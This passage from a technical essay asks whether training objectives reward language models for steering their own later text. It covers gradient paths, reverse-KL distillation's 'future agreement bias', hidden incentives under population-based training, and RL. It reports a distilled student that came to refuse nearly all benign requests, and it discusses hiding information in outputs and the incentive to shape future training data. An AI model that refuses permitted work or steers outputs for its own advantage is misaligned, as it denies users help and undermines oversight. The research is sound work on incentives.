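The loss on $z$ does not train the first predictor, $g_1$, though $g_1$ may still learn to work out $z$ if that is the best way to predict $y$. Both predictors use the encoder $f$, so if $f$ is too small to serve both well, training will trade some accuracy on one of $y$ and $z$ for accuracy on the other. But training does not reward $f$ for pushing $\hat y$ towards any particular value to make $z$ easier to predict, because $\hat y$ is not an input to $g_2$.

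Suppose that $g_2$ received the model's own prediction $\hat y$ instead. If gradients could flow back through $\hat y$, the encoder would gain from making $g_1$ output something useful for predicting $z$, even if that made the prediction of $y$ worse. Training would then reward the Fibonacci trick described earlier, which hides one number in the decimals of another. Blocking the gradient at $\hat y$ would remove this reward without changing the inputs. So the second part of the test is whether the training update gives an output credit for its effect on later inputs, when it has one.

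### Feeding a model its own latent states

Noci and colleagues note that Latent Lookahead is differentiable throughout because it samples no tokens while it feeds hidden states back into the model. Gradients from later predictions therefore flow back through every hidden state that the model reused.

This rewards the model for storing information that helps its later predictions. The state that goes back into the input would normally also produce the next-token prediction, so storing information for later steps could interfere with that prediction, as in the Fibonacci trick. But the targets are all still true tokens from the training texts. A hidden state can make the second token easier to predict by recording information about it, but this doesn't change how many training texts begin with A. Shifting the prediction towards A therefore still raises the next-token loss by 0.511 and makes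 the later targets no easier to predict.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes how a developer can control this credit in a model with similar feedback. Detaching the hidden states between passes removes the gradient paths through them, while running $K$ passes without detaching them keeps paths of up to $K-1$ feedback steps. This choice matters more in later training on generated text, where the exact gradient for a token includes its direct effect and the effects of all the earlier hidden states. Training that way could reward the model for hidden states that change the text it writes.

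DiffusionGemma also receives its own earlier predictions. At each refinement step, it averages the embeddings of the tokens it gives high probability, passes the result through a small network, and adds it to the next step's input. In the fine-tuning toolkit that Google released with the model, half of the training examples include such a signal from an earlier run. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* specifies that the target in the fine-tuning loss is the real text, with or without this signal. In the A and B language, a first run that leaned towards A would therefore mislead the second run on every text that began with B. At most, training could reward the model for making first predictions that help the second run predict the real text.

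### Scoring the model's own text

Training does reward steering when the model writes the text and is scored on what it wrote. The obvious score is how probable the text is under the data distribution. Huszár considered this score as a description of how people judge generated text. In this description, they judge how natural a sample seems, without checking whether the model could also have written everything else that people write.

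With this score, always choosing A is best. The A text has a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.693, while each B text has a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.079. The first token contributes 0.693 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the later tokens, and the score rewards the model for steering them.

Huszár points out that an entropy term, which rewards variety, removes the problem. If $Q$ is the model's distribution over texts and $P$ is the data's, the combined loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

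$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\log P(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\log Q(x).$$

It reaches its minimum of zero when $Q = P$. The table compares three models that all predict the second token correctly and differ only in how often they output A.

| Probability of A | Loss on real text | Cost of own samples under the data | Own samples with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
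| 0.9 | 1.897 | 0.832 | 0.368 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The entropy term offsets B's disadvantage. B's continuations score 1.386 lower under the data, but choosing evenly among four of them adds exactly 1.386 in entropy. The two first tokens are then equally good, as they should be. The output still affects the later text, and the later text still affects the score, but the model no longer gains by steering.

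This balance depends on the model handling the continuations correctly. Suppose it has learned what follows A, but after B it always writes the same one of the four tokens. The divergence after B is then ln 4, and until the model fixes that mistake, it can lower its loss by writing B less often. The best first prediction under the reverse divergence multiplies each token's true probability by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence that follows it, and then normalizes. The weights are 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 for B, so A should get 80% instead of its true 50%. An objective can therefore reward steering during training even if the model that minimizes it matches the true distribution.

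### Distillation on the student's own text

This happens in practice in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes text and a stronger teacher model scores it. When the loss is the reverse divergence over whole texts, the student comes to favour tokens after which it already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) call this effect a future agreement bias in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*.

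They proved how bad this can get on a binary tree, where the student has to turn left at each of $L$ levels. The teacher nearly always turns left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere, so after a wrong first turn it already matches the teacher exactly. After one update on the whole-text loss, the student puts nearly all its probability on the wrong first turn. Recovering takes a number of updates that grows exponentially with $L^2$. Matching the teacher one token at a time takes on the order of $L \ln L$ updates and never makes the first turn worse. A transformer trained on a tree with 15 levels made the same mistake and corrected it only after learning the later turns.

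Strauss and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student trained on the whole-text loss ended up refusing nearly all of them, while students trained one token at a time moved towards the teacher's refusal rates. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave little room for the student's predictions to differ from the teacher's, whereas helpful answers can vary widely.

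This is the clearest evidence in the section that a steering incentive can shape a language model's behaviour. The gradient strengthens whatever first tokens lead to low-loss text, so the model doesn't need to plan or know what it is doing. The bias can also be useful. If a problem has several solutions and the student already handles one well, favouring that one may be the fastest way to learn the task.

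### When training ignores the incentive

Token-by-token distillation also uses text written by the student, so the student's early tokens change the inputs on which it is later scored. It avoids the bias because the update treats the sampled text as fixed. Each prediction therefore gets credit only for matching the teacher at its own position, not for making later positions easier.

Token-by-token and whole-text training differ more in their updates than in their objectives. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows that, for texts of a fixed length, the summed token-by-token reverse divergence has the same expected value as the whole-text one. But training uses a semi-gradient, which leaves out the effect of the model's choices on the text it will see. The leading alternatives differ in how much of that effect they restore. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy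 Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) compares updates that credit a token only with its immediate score, updates that also credit it with all later scores, and versions that discount the later ones.

The version in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* sets the discount factor to zero, so each token is trained without regard to later ones. The company describes a higher discount factor as more mathematically correct but found that it didn't improve performance. Here the short-sighted update was chosen for convenience, and a developer could undo it by raising the discount factor.

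*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes hidden incentives from revealed ones. A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Ordinary pretraining on fixed text gives a model no incentive to steer later text, while token-by-token distillation does give it one, but the update keeps it hidden.

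Their simplest experiment resembles the A and B language. A learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted zero. When the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best, many learners predicted more than 0.5. The loss was the same, but the selection step compared learners after their predictions had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their own task easier.

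A discount factor of zero isn't a complete safeguard either. In a second experiment, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and training was meant to count only the immediate reward. Agents trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, still sometimes learned to cooperate with their future selves. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier influence, solved both problems but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

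These results make the choice of evaluation important for pretraining. If a developer compares training runs by their loss on held-out human text, steering cannot help, because the text is the same for every run. Comparing runs by scores on text the models generate could favour a model that steers, even if the training loss does not reward steering.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on generated text usually credits each token with the reward for the whole text. If a certain opening tends to lead to a well-rated answer, training makes that opening more likely. This rewards the model for steering later text, usually by design. A penalty for diverging from a reference model limits this steering, much as the entropy term does in the A and B language, but doesn't remove the incentive.

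Some models first trained with a loss that ignores the effects of their outputs acquire an incentive to steer later text in a later stage of training. DiffusionGemma's second training stage rewards the model's own generations. In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, a teacher scores a block of tokens the student generated, so an early token changes the targets for later ones. A next-token model trained on its own text with a reward for the whole answer has the same incentive, so the incentive does not come from using many positions at once, as both of these methods do.

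### Does the objective's horizon carry over to the model?

The test concerns what training rewards, but a trained model's horizon may differ from its objective's. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour can still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is removed. Some researchers also suspect that predicting people who pursue goals requires goal-directed computation, which could later serve other goals.

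It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is steering later text. The December 2022 LessWrong post whose comments contained the "a" or "an" argument reported an experiment in which more than 1,000 prompts asked models to choose between two options with equal probability. The options were labelled with neutral letters. When one option was toxic, three of four fine-tuned InstructGPT models from OpenAI favoured the letter of the harmless one. This looked as if the models were avoiding text they would have to write later. The experimenters then realised that a model could avoid a letter just because it appeared next to toxic words in the prompt. A commenter added that even a plain next-token model would avoid the toxic option if the prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, because that would be the correct prediction.

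The post also proposes a cleaner test. Suppose that in the training data the word "this" appears 9,999 times in varied sentences and once before a strange symbol followed by a very long run of the letter "a". A model that matched the frequencies in the data would produce the symbol after "this" about once in 10,000 times. A model that steered towards predictable text would produce it much more often, because the run of "a" that follows is easy to predict. Such cases are hard to find in a real training set, where a model might also over-predict a rare symbol for other reasons.

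### Generated text in the training data

Another objection is that models now influence pretraining data. People publish text that models have written, and developers train later models on it, so a model's output can affect the targets on which its successor is scored.

In the A and B language, suppose that a biased model begins 90% of its texts with A, and that these texts make up half of the next training set. Then 70% of the texts in that set begin with A. A successor that correctly gives A a probability of 0.7 has a total loss of 1.027 instead of 1.386, so the first model's bias has made its successor's task easier.

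No gradient rewards the first model for changing its successor's training data, because its own training had already finished. The successor's best response is still to predict the new proportions accurately. Krueger and colleagues' population experiment suggests how the incentive might nevertheless be revealed. If developers repeatedly kept the models with the lowest loss on data that those models had helped to write, they would be selecting for influence over the data. This is possible but has not been observed, and evaluating every model on the same human text would prevent it. A harder problem arises if a model recognises that it is predicting its own output. Several predictions may then each come true if the model makes them, and the loss gives no clear reason to choose one over another.

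### Does the horizon within a sentence matter?

Another commenter on the 2022 post doubted that myopia about the next few words has much to do with myopia about actions in the world. A developer could remove nearly all the short-sightedness within a sentence by using beam search to look for the text with the highest overall probability, but the commenter found it hard to believe that this would meaningfully affect whether a system was aligned.

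In the A and B language, beam search always produces the A text, because its probability of 1/2 is higher than 1/8. A model trained to maximise the probability of its own samples would produce the same output, but the model underlying beam search can assign accurate probabilities, and the search only compares finished texts. A preference for easy continuations is therefore weak evidence of anything dangerous.

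The objection is persuasive about distance, since predicting four tokens instead of one doesn't bring a model much closer to pursuing a goal over weeks. It is less persuasive about the kind of reward, because an incentive to choose words for their effects can extend over a whole conversation or task if training scores the model on the outcome. Others in the discussion would call a model "non-myopic" only if it accepts a worse result in one episode to gain something in another. Pretraining objectives score each text separately, so looking further ahead within a text doesn't reward that trade.
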